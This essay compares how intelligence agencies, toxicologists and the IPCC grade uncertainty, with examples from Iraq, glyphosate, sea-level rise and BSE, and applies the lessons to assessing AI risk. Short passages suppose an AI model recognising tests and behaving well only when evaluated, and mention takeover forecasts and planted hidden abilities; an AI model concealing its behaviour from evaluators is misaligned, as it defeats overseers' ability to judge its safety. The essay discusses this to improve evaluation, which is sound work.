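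The missing information matters more for some decisions than for others. Officials considering stricter safety rules for virus laboratories hardly need to know whether the probability that a laboratory caused the pandemic is 45% or 55%, since even a 20% chance could justify the expense. A public accusation against China would require a high probability and strong evidence, and the CIA offered neither. Low confidence can also be a reason to wait for more information, but intelligence officials said the question might never be settled because Chinese authorities were not cooperating.

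### How accurate the forecasts are

Intelligence forecasts can be accurate despite notorious failures. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. The forecasts were well calibrated, and analysts generally gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. Their main fault was underconfidence, which means their probabilities were too close to 50% given how much they knew. A forecaster is underconfident if, for example, events rated at 80% happen 90% of the time. The analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy.

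That is nearly the opposite of what happened over Iraq. Part of the explanation may be that forecasters soon learn whether an election or a ceasefire took place, while analysts who misjudged a secret weapons programme might not find out for years. An average over many forecasts can also hide a group of related errors. The judgements about Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all relied on the presumption that Saddam was hiding something, so that one mistake made all of them wrong.

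Confidence levels have a weaker record than the likelihood forecasts. According to the 2019 paper released by ODNI, most agencies used the levels high, moderate and low but disagreed about how to choose one. All gave most weight to the quality of their sources. Some also considered how many assumptions they had made, how hard the question was and whether someone might be deceiving them. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate". Despite years of revised guidance, the agencies had not shown that the levels accurately conveyed how uncertain a judgement was. The researchers asked readers whether the agencies should reinforce, refine or replace the levels, or do nothing.

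Training might reduce some of the inconsistency. In two experiments, Marcoci and colleagues asked people to grade written solutions to invented intelligence problems against the ICD 203 standards, which include expressing uncertainty properly. Basic training made the graders agree more with one another and with experts, though the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the scores for separate standards. The researchers did not test whether reports that score well are more accurate. They also studied people who grade reports, so their results cannot show that analysts in different agencies mean the same thing by "moderate confidence".

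### From hidden weapons to AI models

The lesson from Iraq that applies best to AI is about concealment. When an AI model recognises a test and behaves well, its assessors face much the same problem as the CIA did with Saddam, who had a history of deception. They would be naive to take every clean result at face value, but if they explain every one as concealment, no test can change their minds. If they named indicators in advance, as ICD 203 recommends, they would have to say which result would lower their estimate of the threat.

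Intelligence methods for judging intentions apply less consistently to AI threats. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, British officials judge the likelihood of a terrorist or cyber attack from the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. This approach suits AI misuse, where the attackers are people. It also shows the limits of capability tests. A trial like Anthropic's, which measured how far Claude Opus 4 improved novices' plans for acquiring a biological weapon, provides evidence about capability but little about how many people want such a weapon. The approach is harder to apply to misalignment because researchers disagree about how to identify a model's goals and whether "intent" is the right word for them.

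Unlike intelligence analysts studying a foreign government, AI researchers can run the same model thousands of times, examine its internal activity, or plant a hidden ability in a copy and see whether testers find it. They can also often publish their methods and results, while an intelligence agency has to protect its sources and asks readers to trust its summary. AI assessors therefore have less excuse for giving only a label such as "moderate confidence". But much of the evidence about a new model comes from the company that wants to sell it. American intelligence analysts are supposed to describe a source's motivation and possible bias, and a reviewer who relies on a developer's own tests can do the same.

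Mandel and Barnes could see from past forecasts that the Canadian analysts were underconfident, and could adjust the probabilities to correct for it. Forecasts of AI takeover have no comparable record, so nobody can tell whether they should be adjusted, or in which direction.

The official probability terms are also too coarse for rare disasters. A British analyst could call both a 4% chance and a 0.01% chance a "remote chance", although the first is 400 times as large. The American table has no term for probabilities below 1%. If a precaution is worth taking only when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1%, an official cannot tell from the British term whether to take it.

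## How do toxicologists judge chemicals without human evidence?

Toxicologists set limits for chemicals in food, water and workplaces, usually without having tested those chemicals on people. Experiments that might poison someone are unethical, so most of the evidence is "only indirectly relevant", according to the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Guidance document on evaluating and expressing uncertainty in hazard characterization*. Much of it comes from rats and mice. Toxicologists traditionally find a dose that seems harmless to animals and divide it by a large round number to get the limit. An intelligence analyst with indirect evidence states a likelihood and, separately, how good the evidence is, but toxicologists have traditionally stated neither.

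### From animal doses to human limits

Researchers give groups of animals different daily doses of a chemical, often for two years, and compare them with animals that received none. The highest dose at which they see no harm is the *no observed adverse effect level*, or NOAEL. Suppose it is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Assessors divide this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, which gives 5. They divide by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives 0.5, or 30 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms.

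Toxicologists call these divisors *uncertainty factors*, and they add more where the evidence has gaps. For example, if nobody has studied a chemical's effects on pregnancy, an extra factor of 3 would lower the limit to about 0.17, and a factor of 10 to 0.05. Another factor allows for studies that were too short, and experts disagree about its size. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), describes a large database whose compilers used a factor of 3, while EFSA recommends 2.

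A no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) depends partly on which doses the researchers tried. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona et al., 2017) lists two-year studies of the weedkiller glyphosate in the same strain of mouse. One team tried 157, 814 and 4,841 milligrams per kilogram and saw harm at 814, so its NOAEL was 157, though the harm could have begun at any dose between the two. Another team saw no adverse effect at 1,000, its highest dose. The NOAEL also depends on group size. If none of 50 animals falls ill at a dose, the true rate of illness could still be about 6%, by the rule of three.

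Many assessors now prefer a *benchmark dose* to a NOAEL, the highest tested dose at which a study found no harm. They fit a curve to the results at all doses, estimate the dose that causes a chosen effect, such as a 5% change in body weight, and set the limit starting from the lower end of the estimate's error margin. A small study leads to a stricter limit with this method because its error margin is wider, whereas with a NOAEL it tends to lead to a looser limit because it is more likely to miss the harm.

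Neither method shows how much risk remains at the final limit. In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, Chiu and Slob (2015) point out that regulators generally presume exposure below the limit to be safe without calculating the remaining risk, and can say only that risks "cannot be excluded" above it. An official could not use either method to estimate how many illnesses a factory would prevent by cutting workers' exposure from 1 milligram to 0.5.

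The limit of 0.5 is therefore a convention for acting under ignorance. It doesn't imply a one in a hundred chance of harm, or any other probability. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2005) similarly describes its *default options* as approaches it can apply when scientific information about a substance's effects on health is unavailable.

Such a convention is practical because a committee can examine it once and then use it many times. EFSA's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) treats differences between species and between people as "standard" uncertainties, which the usual factor of 100 often covers. Assessors need to evaluate only what is unusual about a case, such as a badly reported study. If they find nothing unusual, EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* lets them report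 the result without expressing any uncertainty. A plain verdict of "safe" may therefore involve a great deal of uncertainty that the regulator has already allowed for.

### Chemicals that nobody has tested

When a chemical has no useful toxicity data and people take in only a little of it, assessors can compare that exposure with a *threshold of toxicological concern*, a daily dose below which harm is improbable for chemicals of similar structure. According to More and colleagues, researchers derived these thresholds from 2,941 no-observed-adverse-effect levels (NOAELs) for 613 chemicals. They kept the most cautious NOAEL for each chemical and sorted the chemicals into three classes by structure. For each class, they found the dose that 95% of the chemicals' NOAELs exceeded and divided it by 100.

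For Class III chemicals, whose structures give no strong reason to presume safety, that starting point was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram a day, so the threshold is 1.5 micrograms. Class I, which contains simple substances that the body breaks down efficiently, has a threshold of 30 micrograms. Chemicals that might damage DNA have a separate threshold of 0.0025 micrograms, 600 times lower than Class III's.

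This method comes closer to giving a probability than an ordinary limit does, because it starts from a background rate. About 5% of the tested chemicals in a class were more toxic than the starting point. A chemical five times more toxic than the starting point would still have a NOAEL 20 times the threshold. But EFSA describes the probability of harm below the threshold as "low" without giving a figure.

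The background rate also applies only if the untested chemical resembles the tested ones. Class II contained just 28 chemicals, so its threshold depends heavily on the one or two most toxic. For this reason, EFSA's scientists recommended in 2012 that assessors treat Class II chemicals as Class III, though a later workshop brought Class II back. The Class III threshold has more support. *Threshold of Toxicological Concern* later checked it using chemicals known to cause cancer without damaging DNA and arrived at 2 micrograms, close to the original 1.5.

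EFSA does not allow the method where European law requires toxicity data or where assessors already have enough data for a full assessment. If exposure to a chemical exceeds the threshold, assessors need another method to judge it, but they don't conclude that it is dangerous.

### From factors to probabilities

Chiu and Slob developed a way to replace the fixed factors with probabilities, alongside a project of the International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS), which WHO helps to run. They first separate differences in people's sensitivity from uncertainty about how large those differences are for a particular chemical, which a single factor of 10 combines. More research can reduce this epistemic uncertainty, but it won't change how much people actually differ.

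In one example, toxicologists first estimate that the dose that changes a rat's body weight by 5% is between 5.6 and 11 milligrams per kilogram a day. Each range in this example leaves a 5% chance that the true value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. They then use past comparisons between species to estimate that the dose with the same effect on a typical person is between 0.53 and 5.5. Finally, they use 63 datasets on how people differ to estimate the dose that would affect only the most sensitive 1% of people. That range is 0.031 to 1.4, so its upper end is about 45 times its lower end.

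A regulator who wants a 95% probability that no more than 1% of people would suffer the effect would set the limit at 0.031. The traditional method divides 5.6 by 100 and gives 0.056, nearly twice as much. Under Chiu and Slob's distributions, the probability that this higher limit would protect people equally well is about 90%. The traditional limit is not unreasonable, but the factor of 100 did not show how much protection it gave. Chiu and Slob's method still assumes that the effect seen in rats could occur in people, and does not estimate the probability of that.

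*Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data*, published in 2026, notes that the EPA "has yet to codify" a probabilistic approach. It compares the traditional and probabilistic methods for HFPO-DA, a fluorinated industrial chemical. The traditional limit is again looser, at 0.001 milligrams per kilogram a day, compared with 0.0005 for the probabilistic limit.

EFSA has gone further since 2018, requiring assessors to state in every assessment the sources of uncertainty and their overall effect on the conclusion, preferably as a probability. Benford and colleagues provide nine terms, from "almost impossible" to "almost certain", adapted from a lexicon that climate scientists use. "Unlikely" means 10–33%, "about as likely as not" 33–66% and "likely" 66–90%. Assessors must choose the range first and print it beside the word. Printing the range matters because American intelligence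 analysts would call a 60% chance "likely", whereas EFSA would call it "about as likely as not". Assessors who cannot exclude any part of the probability scale must report that the question is "inconclusive".

Assessors also have to list every uncertainty that they could not include in the probability, say what they assumed about it, and avoid calling it "minor", "negligible" or "unlikely". An assessor needs some idea of an uncertainty's size to justify these words, and in that case should widen the probability range to include it. The stated probability holds only if the assumptions do, and the list shows readers what those assumptions are.

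The guidance also shows how to combine rough estimates. Suppose there is less than a 10% chance that a food contains over 10 milligrams of a contaminant per kilogram, and less than a 5% chance that someone eats over 0.2 kilograms of it a day. The chance that the person takes in over 2 milligrams a day is then below 15%. This holds even if the two amounts are related, such as when the most contaminated food is also the most popular.

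These probabilities are still judgements. For *Welfare of broilers on farm*, a report on chickens, EFSA's experts each chose a range (above 50%, above 66% or above 90%) to describe how certain they were of a conclusion. They then discussed their reasons and agreed on one range. A reader learns roughly how sure the group was, but not whether its members disagreed widely at first.

### When "probably" is not a probability

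Toxicologists also use categories to report how strong the evidence of a danger is. The US National Academies' *EPA's 2005 Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* reproduces the EPA's five labels for cancer: "carcinogenic to humans", "likely to be carcinogenic", "suggestive evidence", "inadequate information to assess carcinogenic potential" and "not likely to be carcinogenic". The EPA warns that "likely" here does not correspond to a quantifiable probability.

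"Inadequate information" is the most useful of these labels for threats with little direct evidence, because it keeps a weak negative result from being mistaken for evidence of safety. The EPA applies it when there are hardly any data, when equally good studies conflict, or when the results are negative but not robust. A chemical typically qualifies as "not likely" only if there are well-conducted negative studies in both sexes of at least two suitable animal species, or good evidence that the effects seen in animals do not occur in people. Even then, the label covers only the circumstances studied, so a chemical may be "not likely" to cause cancer when swallowed but "likely" to do so when inhaled. "Inadequate" can describe both a chemical nobody has studied and one that many researchers have studied with conflicting results, so the reader still needs the explanation that comes with it.

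The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, also grades evidence. It classifies agents as carcinogenic to people (Group 1), "probably" carcinogenic (2A), "possibly" carcinogenic (2B) or not classifiable (3). These groups reflect how strong the evidence is that an agent is a hazard, not how potent it is or how much of it people encounter. A chemical that gave cancer to one user in ten would be in the same group as one that gave it to one in a million if the evidence for both were equally strong. IARC's *Preamble* (2019) explains that the agency identifies hazards even where the risk seems low, because exposure may be widespread and has not been measured in many populations. That year IARC changed the title of its assessment series from the "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" to the "identification of carcinogenic hazards".

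The change came four years after a public dispute over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. Nature's *Debate rages over herbicide's cancer risk* (2015) and Tarazona and colleagues describe three official conclusions:

| Body | Question | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| IARC, March 2015 | Can glyphosate, or products containing it, cause cancer? | "Probably carcinogenic" |
| EFSA, November 2015 | Can glyphosate itself cause cancer? | "Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard" |
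| UN panel on pesticide residues, 2016 | Does glyphosate in the diet endanger people? | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk |

Reuters' *Mixed message on weed-killer reflects reality of scientific uncertainty* (2015) told readers that glyphosate was "unlikely" to cause cancer according to EFSA, but "probably" did according to IARC. IARC had not said that people who use the weedkiller will probably get cancer, although this wording makes it sound that way. Its conclusion is compatible with that of the UN panel, which could not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice but thought the amounts in people's food unlikely to harm them.

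IARC and EFSA disagreed about whether glyphosate can cause cancer. Specialists told Reuters that both agencies were probably right in their own contexts, because IARC dealt with hazard and EFSA with risk. That is true of their general roles, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement, because EFSA's sentence was also about a "carcinogenic hazard", which Nature's opening line changed to a "cancer risk".

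EFSA and IARC disagreed about glyphosate partly because they used different evidence. EFSA considered five valid animal studies that IARC had not seen, because IARC uses only published data and the companies had not published theirs. EFSA also attributed some signs of DNA damage to other ingredients in the weedkillers. The two agencies also weighed the same human studies differently. Some studies that compared cancer patients with healthy people had linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. The only study then available that had followed users over time put their risk at 1.1 times the normal rate, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 1.9. EFSA's experts gave more weight to that study, but its results were compatible with both no effect and nearly double the risk.

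An outsider cannot easily tell who was right. Tarazona and several colleagues worked for EFSA and had taken part in its assessment, while IARC's Kathryn Guyton told Nature that she could not always follow how EFSA had reached its conclusions. Neither side seems to be consistently more cautious. Tarazona and colleagues found that the EU's and IARC's classifications matched for about half of 53 pesticides, while the EU was stricter for 14 and IARC for 11.

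The dispute and the confusion over wording continue. In September 2026 the risk committee of the EU's chemicals agency decided that a new study did not change its view that glyphosate "does not warrant a classification for carcinogenicity". Food Safety reported the decision and said EU agencies hold that glyphosate "is not carcinogenic". But under the EU system, "no classification" means that there is not enough evidence to call a substance carcinogenic, not that it has been found harmless.

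### Are safety factors too cautious?

Critics have long complained that each uncertainty factor is a worst case and that multiplying them compounds the caution. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* describes an early proposal that assumes a factor of 10 is large enough for 95% of chemicals and that the typical chemical needs only about 3. If two such factors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a combined factor of 51 is enough for 95% of chemicals, and the customary 100 covers 99%. With three factors, about 230 is enough for 95%, but the customary product is 1,000. Maertens, Golden and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that realistic estimates of uncertainty may therefore allow smaller margins.

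Probabilistic analyses may also require larger safety factors. The traditional limits for the rat example and for HFPO-DA were both looser than the probabilistic ones, partly because the usual factor of 10 for differences between people is not really a worst case. In the WHO spreadsheet used for HFPO-DA, the factor needed to protect all but the most sensitive 1% of people ranges from about 2 to 42. Multiplying cautious factors does compound the caution, but this can't show that a particular limit is too strict unless each factor was cautious to begin with.

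A second criticism is that the factors hide value judgements. Using a factor of 100 settles three political questions without stating them: how severe an effect must be to matter, what share of people a limit should protect and how sure the regulator should be. Chiu and Slob's method makes these choices explicit, but somebody still has to make them. EFSA's answer, if a law requires a plain "safe" or "not safe", is that officials and scientists should agree beforehand how probable safety must be to count as practically certain. The scientists then judge whether the evidence reaches that level.

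Regulators can also keep using default factors after the evidence no longer supports them. Chiu and Slob wrote in 2015 that the methods for setting limits had changed relatively little since regulators first used them. The US National Research Council had already proposed estimating the risk at low doses for all kinds of harm. *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* called this proposal a significant departure from the EPA's practice.

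Defenders reply that a rough rule is appropriate when knowledge is limited. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* rejects the charge that the factors are arbitrary, quoting the maxim that an educated mind is content with as much precision as the subject permits. A stronger defence is that a default factor treats every company alike and rewards those that produce better evidence, since regulators increasingly let data on a particular chemical replace the default. But this works only if regulators also make a default stricter when new data show that it is too lenient.

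### Would a safety margin work for AI?

An AI company could copy the toxicologists' method by finding the level at which a model becomes dangerous and staying well below it. To base the size of that margin on evidence, the company would need a measurable dose, a known direction of effect and a record of how far past tests have differed from reality.

The first difficulty in applying toxicologists' methods to AI is finding an equivalent of the dose. A milligram is the same amount in every laboratory, but a test score or a quantity of computing power has no fixed relation to danger. The uplift figure from Anthropic's biological weapons trial resembles a dose, but the company could not say how much real-world danger it represented.

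Toxicologists also assume that more of a chemical does at least as much harm as less of it. A similar assumption is plausible for misuse, because better technical advice should help an attacker more. It is much less certain for misalignment. A chemical's effect does not depend on whether it is being tested, but a model that misbehaves less in tests than its predecessor may be safer, or it may be better at recognising tests.

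Toxicologists can defend a safety factor because they have compared results across species, between short and long studies, and among people, for many chemicals. The largest gap in applying this approach to AI is that nobody has a similar collection of models for which researchers know both the test results and the catastrophic harm that followed. Without one, requiring models to score no more than half the danger level might be prudent, but choosing one half would be a policy decision, and nobody could say how much protection it gave.

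Companies could build part of such a record now. Suppose evaluators recorded how 100 models scored on a hacking test at release, and the best score anyone got from each model over the next year with better tools and prompts. If the later score was less than 1.5 times the first for 95 of the models, a company could divide its danger level by 1.5 and cite those results as evidence for that number. This margin would cover only weak elicitation, and it might fail for a new kind of model. Companies would need a separate record of the gap between test scores and real harm, which is easier to collect for fraud and hacking, where harm already occurs, than for an AI takeover.

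## How do science advisory panels grade what they know?

A government that wants a judgement on a whole field of research can ask a panel of scientists to review it. The best-known panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body with 195 member countries. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adapted its probability terms from the IPCC's. IPCC authors grade likelihood and confidence on separate scales and, unlike American intelligence analysts, they share written rules for what confidence consists of.

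### The two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how authors should judge their confidence in a finding. They first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula, and two teams may give different levels to the same pair of ratings, but more evidence and more agreement should generally mean more confidence. Under the note, authors should not treat the confidence level as a probability.

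Agreement is a weaker basis for confidence than evidence, because experts who talk to each other can end up agreeing without learning anything new. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

The likelihood scale is a probability lexicon with seven main terms. The middle one, "about as likely as not", means 33–66%, and the other six form opposite pairs:

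| Term | Probability | Opposite term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | At least 66% | Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very likely | At least 90% | Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Virtually certain | At least 99% | Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

Most of the IPCC's ranges overlap, unlike EFSA's. An IPCC author who can defend a probability of at least 66%, but not of at least 90%, can write "likely" without ruling out 95%. The disadvantage is that "unlikely" can mean 30% or 0.5%. The IPCC does have a term for probabilities below 1%, "exceptionally unlikely", which the American intelligence table lacks, but the term covers both one in 200 and one in a million.

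Authors may use more of this language as they learn more. If they hardly understand what drives a quantity, they should report only the evidence and agreement. If they know whether it will rise or fall, or its rough size, they can add a confidence level. Once they can defend a range or the probability of an event, they can use a likelihood term. If they have enough information, they should give the numbers instead. They must not write "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know.

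Authors should give the probability of an event only when they have high or very high confidence in it, and they then need not state the confidence level. "Very likely" on its own therefore implies good evidence, but readers need to know the rule to realise this.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors to grade a cause and its effect separately. Scientists may be very sure that a collapsing ice sheet would flood coastal cities without knowing how likely the collapse is. A single grade for "ice-sheet collapse will flood cities" would hide how much they know about the consequences.

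*Climate Change 2021* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), the summary of the IPCC's latest full report on the physical science, grades one finding for both likelihood and confidence. It states with "medium confidence" that if greenhouse gas emissions are very high, the sea will "likely" rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres between 1995–2014 and 2100. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66% that the rise falls within that range. The finding gives no probability that emissions will be that high.

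Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, all of whom had worked with the IPCC, explain the reason for "medium confidence" in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (2023). The chapter combined projections from two large comparisons of ice-sheet models. It used the lower of the two 17th percentiles as the bottom of the range and the higher of the two 83rd percentiles as the top. Both sets of projections therefore give at most a 17% chance of a rise above 1.01 metres. But they include only processes that the IPCC could project with at least medium confidence. If the ice sheets can also collapse in ways the models leave out, the real chance of exceeding 1.01 metres could be higher than 17%.

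American intelligence analysts are not allowed to state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The IPCC combines them, which keeps the warning about the evidence next to the probability, but readers have to know that "medium confidence" does not lower the probability that "likely" stands for.

### How authors use the scales

IPCC authors themselves find this hard. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, invited contributors to IPCC reports to take a survey in 2018. About 350 opened it, though many skipped questions. The researchers asked what range of probabilities best represented "likely" or "very unlikely" when combined with high or medium confidence, and counted how many answers lay inside the official range:

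| Term | With high confidence | With medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

The test was strict, as an answer of 60–80% for "likely" counted as wrong because part of it fell below 66%. But the experts had less excuse for moving both ends of their ranges towards 50% when they saw "medium confidence", because that grade describes the evidence and shouldn't change the probability.

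Authors also broke the rule against stating a confidence level when evidence and agreement were both low. Only 12% followed it. Unfamiliarity with the guidance may be part of the problem. Of the 16 physical scientists who answered the question, 81% said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with about half of the life scientists, social scientists and engineers. One respondent doubted that the scales suited every field, asking "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?"

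Other critics say the reports sound too unsure. In *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the IPCC's 2013 report on physical science. In its summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were low or medium, and 58% of the likelihood terms were only "likely" or "unlikely". They called this tone "remarkably conservative", given the overwhelming agreement among scientists that people are changing the climate.

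They blame the guidance, the complexity of the climate and fear of political attack. Complexity matters because one well-established effect can have many less certain causes. The 2013 authors stated as fact that the planet was absorbing extra energy, but graded ten influences on that change, six of them at low or medium confidence.

The count does not show that the authors were too cautious. They may state overwhelming findings as facts, without a grade, which would leave their surest conclusions out of the total. A well-calibrated report on difficult questions would also contain many middling terms. Showing excess caution would require comparing the grades with what later happened. Grades can also be overconfident. In 2007 the IPCC called it "very likely" that the Himalayan glaciers would vanish by 2035, when the intended date was about three centuries away. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues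 usefully suggest giving established facts their own top grade, so that nobody has to interpret a missing one.

Governments approve each IPCC summary sentence by sentence, and delegates sometimes contest the terms. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes the negotiations over the 2021 summary. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocal" in the main finding on human influence. The delegates kept the word but applied it to warming of the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system". Germany, by contrast, asked why it was only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming faster than the ocean. The report's authors replied that natural variation could still matter in the near term.

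The IPCC had not updated its uncertainty scales since 2010, despite complaints that the differences between them were unclear, according to *Confident, likely, or both*, which examines three of the panel's special reports.

### What does confidence add to likelihood?

If the probability already reflects everything the authors know, it is unclear why they also need a confidence level. Some IPCC authors told interviewers that the likelihood and confidence scales were interchangeable. Others, according to Kause and colleagues, treated confidence as a judgement about how good the likelihood estimate was.

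Dethier's *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* offers a way to choose between lowering a finding's likelihood and lowering the stated confidence in it when a calculation omits a source of uncertainty. If a panel is reasonably sure that including the source would weaken the finding, it should lower the likelihood. If it cannot tell which way the source would push the result, it should leave the likelihood alone and state less confidence. For example, two studies implied a 90% range of 0.5°C to 1.3°C for the warming that greenhouse gases caused between 1951 and 2010. The IPCC knew that the studies had not captured all the uncertainty, so it called the range "likely" instead of "very likely".

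Kause and colleagues report that other philosophers, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, suggest that a wider range deserves more confidence because it is more likely to contain the true value. The surveyed experts seemed to do the opposite, giving wider ranges with medium confidence than with high confidence. The two positions can be reconciled if the strength of the evidence differs. A forecaster working from one set of evidence can be surer that a river will crest between 1 and 5 metres than between 2 and 3, but would need a wider range to be equally sure if the evidence were weaker.

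Dethier also doubts that an IPCC likelihood is a probability in any single sense. To estimate how much people had warmed the planet by 2010–2019, the IPCC compared three studies that used different methods. One gave a range with a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the evidence and the researchers' starting assumptions. Another used a procedure whose ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time in repeated use. The IPCC chose 0.8°C to 1.3°C, which covers the results of all three studies, and called it "likely". Dethier concludes that the term indicates only how well a claim fits the evidence by the best available methods, and advises against using it directly in a decision calculation.

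That advice is hard for officials to follow, because they need some probability to compare a precaution's cost with the expected loss. But it does give them a way to use the confidence level. They can rely on "likely" more readily when the evidence is strong, and when the evidence is weak they should check whether a different probability would change their decision.

### The ice sheets missing from the range

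The West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests largely on ground below sea level, and scientists have warned since the 1970s that warming could make it disintegrate, but they could not say how probable this was. The IPCC nevertheless called a large Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise this century "unlikely" in 1990 and "very unlikely" in 2001, as Kopp and colleagues recount. In 1995 the IPCC admitted that it knew too little to quantify the risk of a collapse, but still considered the likelihood low. All three reports left rapid ice loss out of their tables of sea-level projections.

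By 2007, satellites and other instruments had recorded changes in the ice that existing models could not explain. The IPCC (2007) acknowledged that some of the key processes had not yet been modelled. It stopped calling rapid ice loss unlikely and said it could not assess the likelihood. It published a model-based range for sea-level rise that excluded rapid ice loss, and noted the exclusion in the column heading. The *Summary for Policymakers* added that if ice flow sped up in line with temperature, the top of the range would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres, and that larger values "cannot be excluded".

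Some scientists praised the decision not to state a likelihood that the evidence could not support. Others thought that a range that left out some of the ice would confuse people. Both groups were partly right. The British government's advisers noticed the warning and in 2009 built a separate high-end scenario for contingency planning, but Kopp and colleagues think other users may have planned for the published range alone.

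The IPCC's 2013 report again gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise, with a caveat that a collapse of Antarctic ice could add several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used the report's figures and had no IPCC author on the team. The IPCC had meant that the range had a probability of about 66%, but none of the five interpreted it that way. Four treated the probability as 90%, and one used the official definition of "likely", 66–100%. Four of the five considered extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one cited the IPCC's caveat as the reason.

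In 2021 the IPCC left rapid ice loss out of its "likely" range for sea-level rise but drew it as a dashed curve on the same chart. It called this a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline". A storyline describes how an outcome could come about, much like a threat model. In this one, floating ice shelves break up early, Antarctica's exposed ice cliffs collapse and Greenland melts faster than projected. Together, these could add more than a metre to sea-level rise by 2100.

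| | 2007 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Range for the highest emissions | 0.26–0.59 metres by the 2090s | 0.63–1.01 metres by 2100 |
| What the range means | Middle 90% of model results, with no stated likelihood | "Likely", medium confidence |
| Rapid ice loss | 0.1–0.2 metres more if flow keeps pace with warming; larger values possible | Total approaching 2 metres, low confidence |
| Where readers find it | Column heading and text | Text and main chart |

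The ranges use different scenarios and starting dates, so they can be compared only roughly, but the later report was much more useful to planners. In 2007, someone designing a sea wall could add 0.2 metres to 0.59 and get about 0.8 metres, but had no figure for a worse case. In 2021, the same person could build a wall for a 1-metre rise on foundations strong enough to support one for a 2-metre rise. The IPCC had also explained in 2019 that the likely range might suit projects that are easy to alter later, while planners of critical infrastructure should consider rises above it.

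Neither report gave a probability for the worst case, so a planner could not calculate whether the stronger foundations were worth the money. It is too early to say how well the new format works, though American federal planners used the 2021 assessment to lower their highest scenario from 2.5 to 2 metres. The IPCC (2026) sent the first draft of its next physical science report to expert reviewers in August.

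The label "low-likelihood, high-impact" is also flawed, and "poorly understood, high-impact" would have been more accurate. In a footnote, Allan and colleagues define a "low-likelihood" outcome as one whose probability is "low or not well known". The ice sheets fit the definition because the probability is not well known, but a reader who sees only the chart will think that scientists have found the outcome improbable.

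### "Remote" risks and mad cow disease

Officials can drop a panel's warning even when it is well worded. British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. In 1988 the government asked a panel led by the zoologist Richard Southwood for advice. The panel had no direct evidence about people, so it relied heavily on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for over two centuries without any known harm to humans. The Southwood report of February 1989 called the risk to people "remote", but warned that the implications would be "extremely serious" if this assessment was wrong.

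The panel also recommended monitoring Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a similar brain disease in people, and keeping cattle offal out of baby food. In November 1989 the government banned the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection, including brain and spinal cord, from all human food.

In public, ministers and officials repeated the word "remote" much more often than the warning. In May 1990, scientists reported a similar disease in a domestic cat, which suggested that BSE might spread to other species through food. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras, and the government's chief medical officer said British beef was safe for everyone to eat. In late 1995, ministers were still telling the public there was no scientific evidence that eating beef caused CJD.

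For most of that period, the absence of human cases was very weak evidence that BSE could not infect people. These diseases can take a decade or more to produce symptoms, so even if thousands of people had caught BSE in the mid-1980s, doctors might have seen no cases by 1990. Waiting for patients to appear therefore had almost no chance of detecting human infection at that stage, and finding no cases was hardly more informative than not looking.

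In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of CJD, probably because of exposure to BSE. The disease has since killed 178 people in Britain. The unit that identified it had begun work in 1990 because of the Southwood panel's advice on monitoring.

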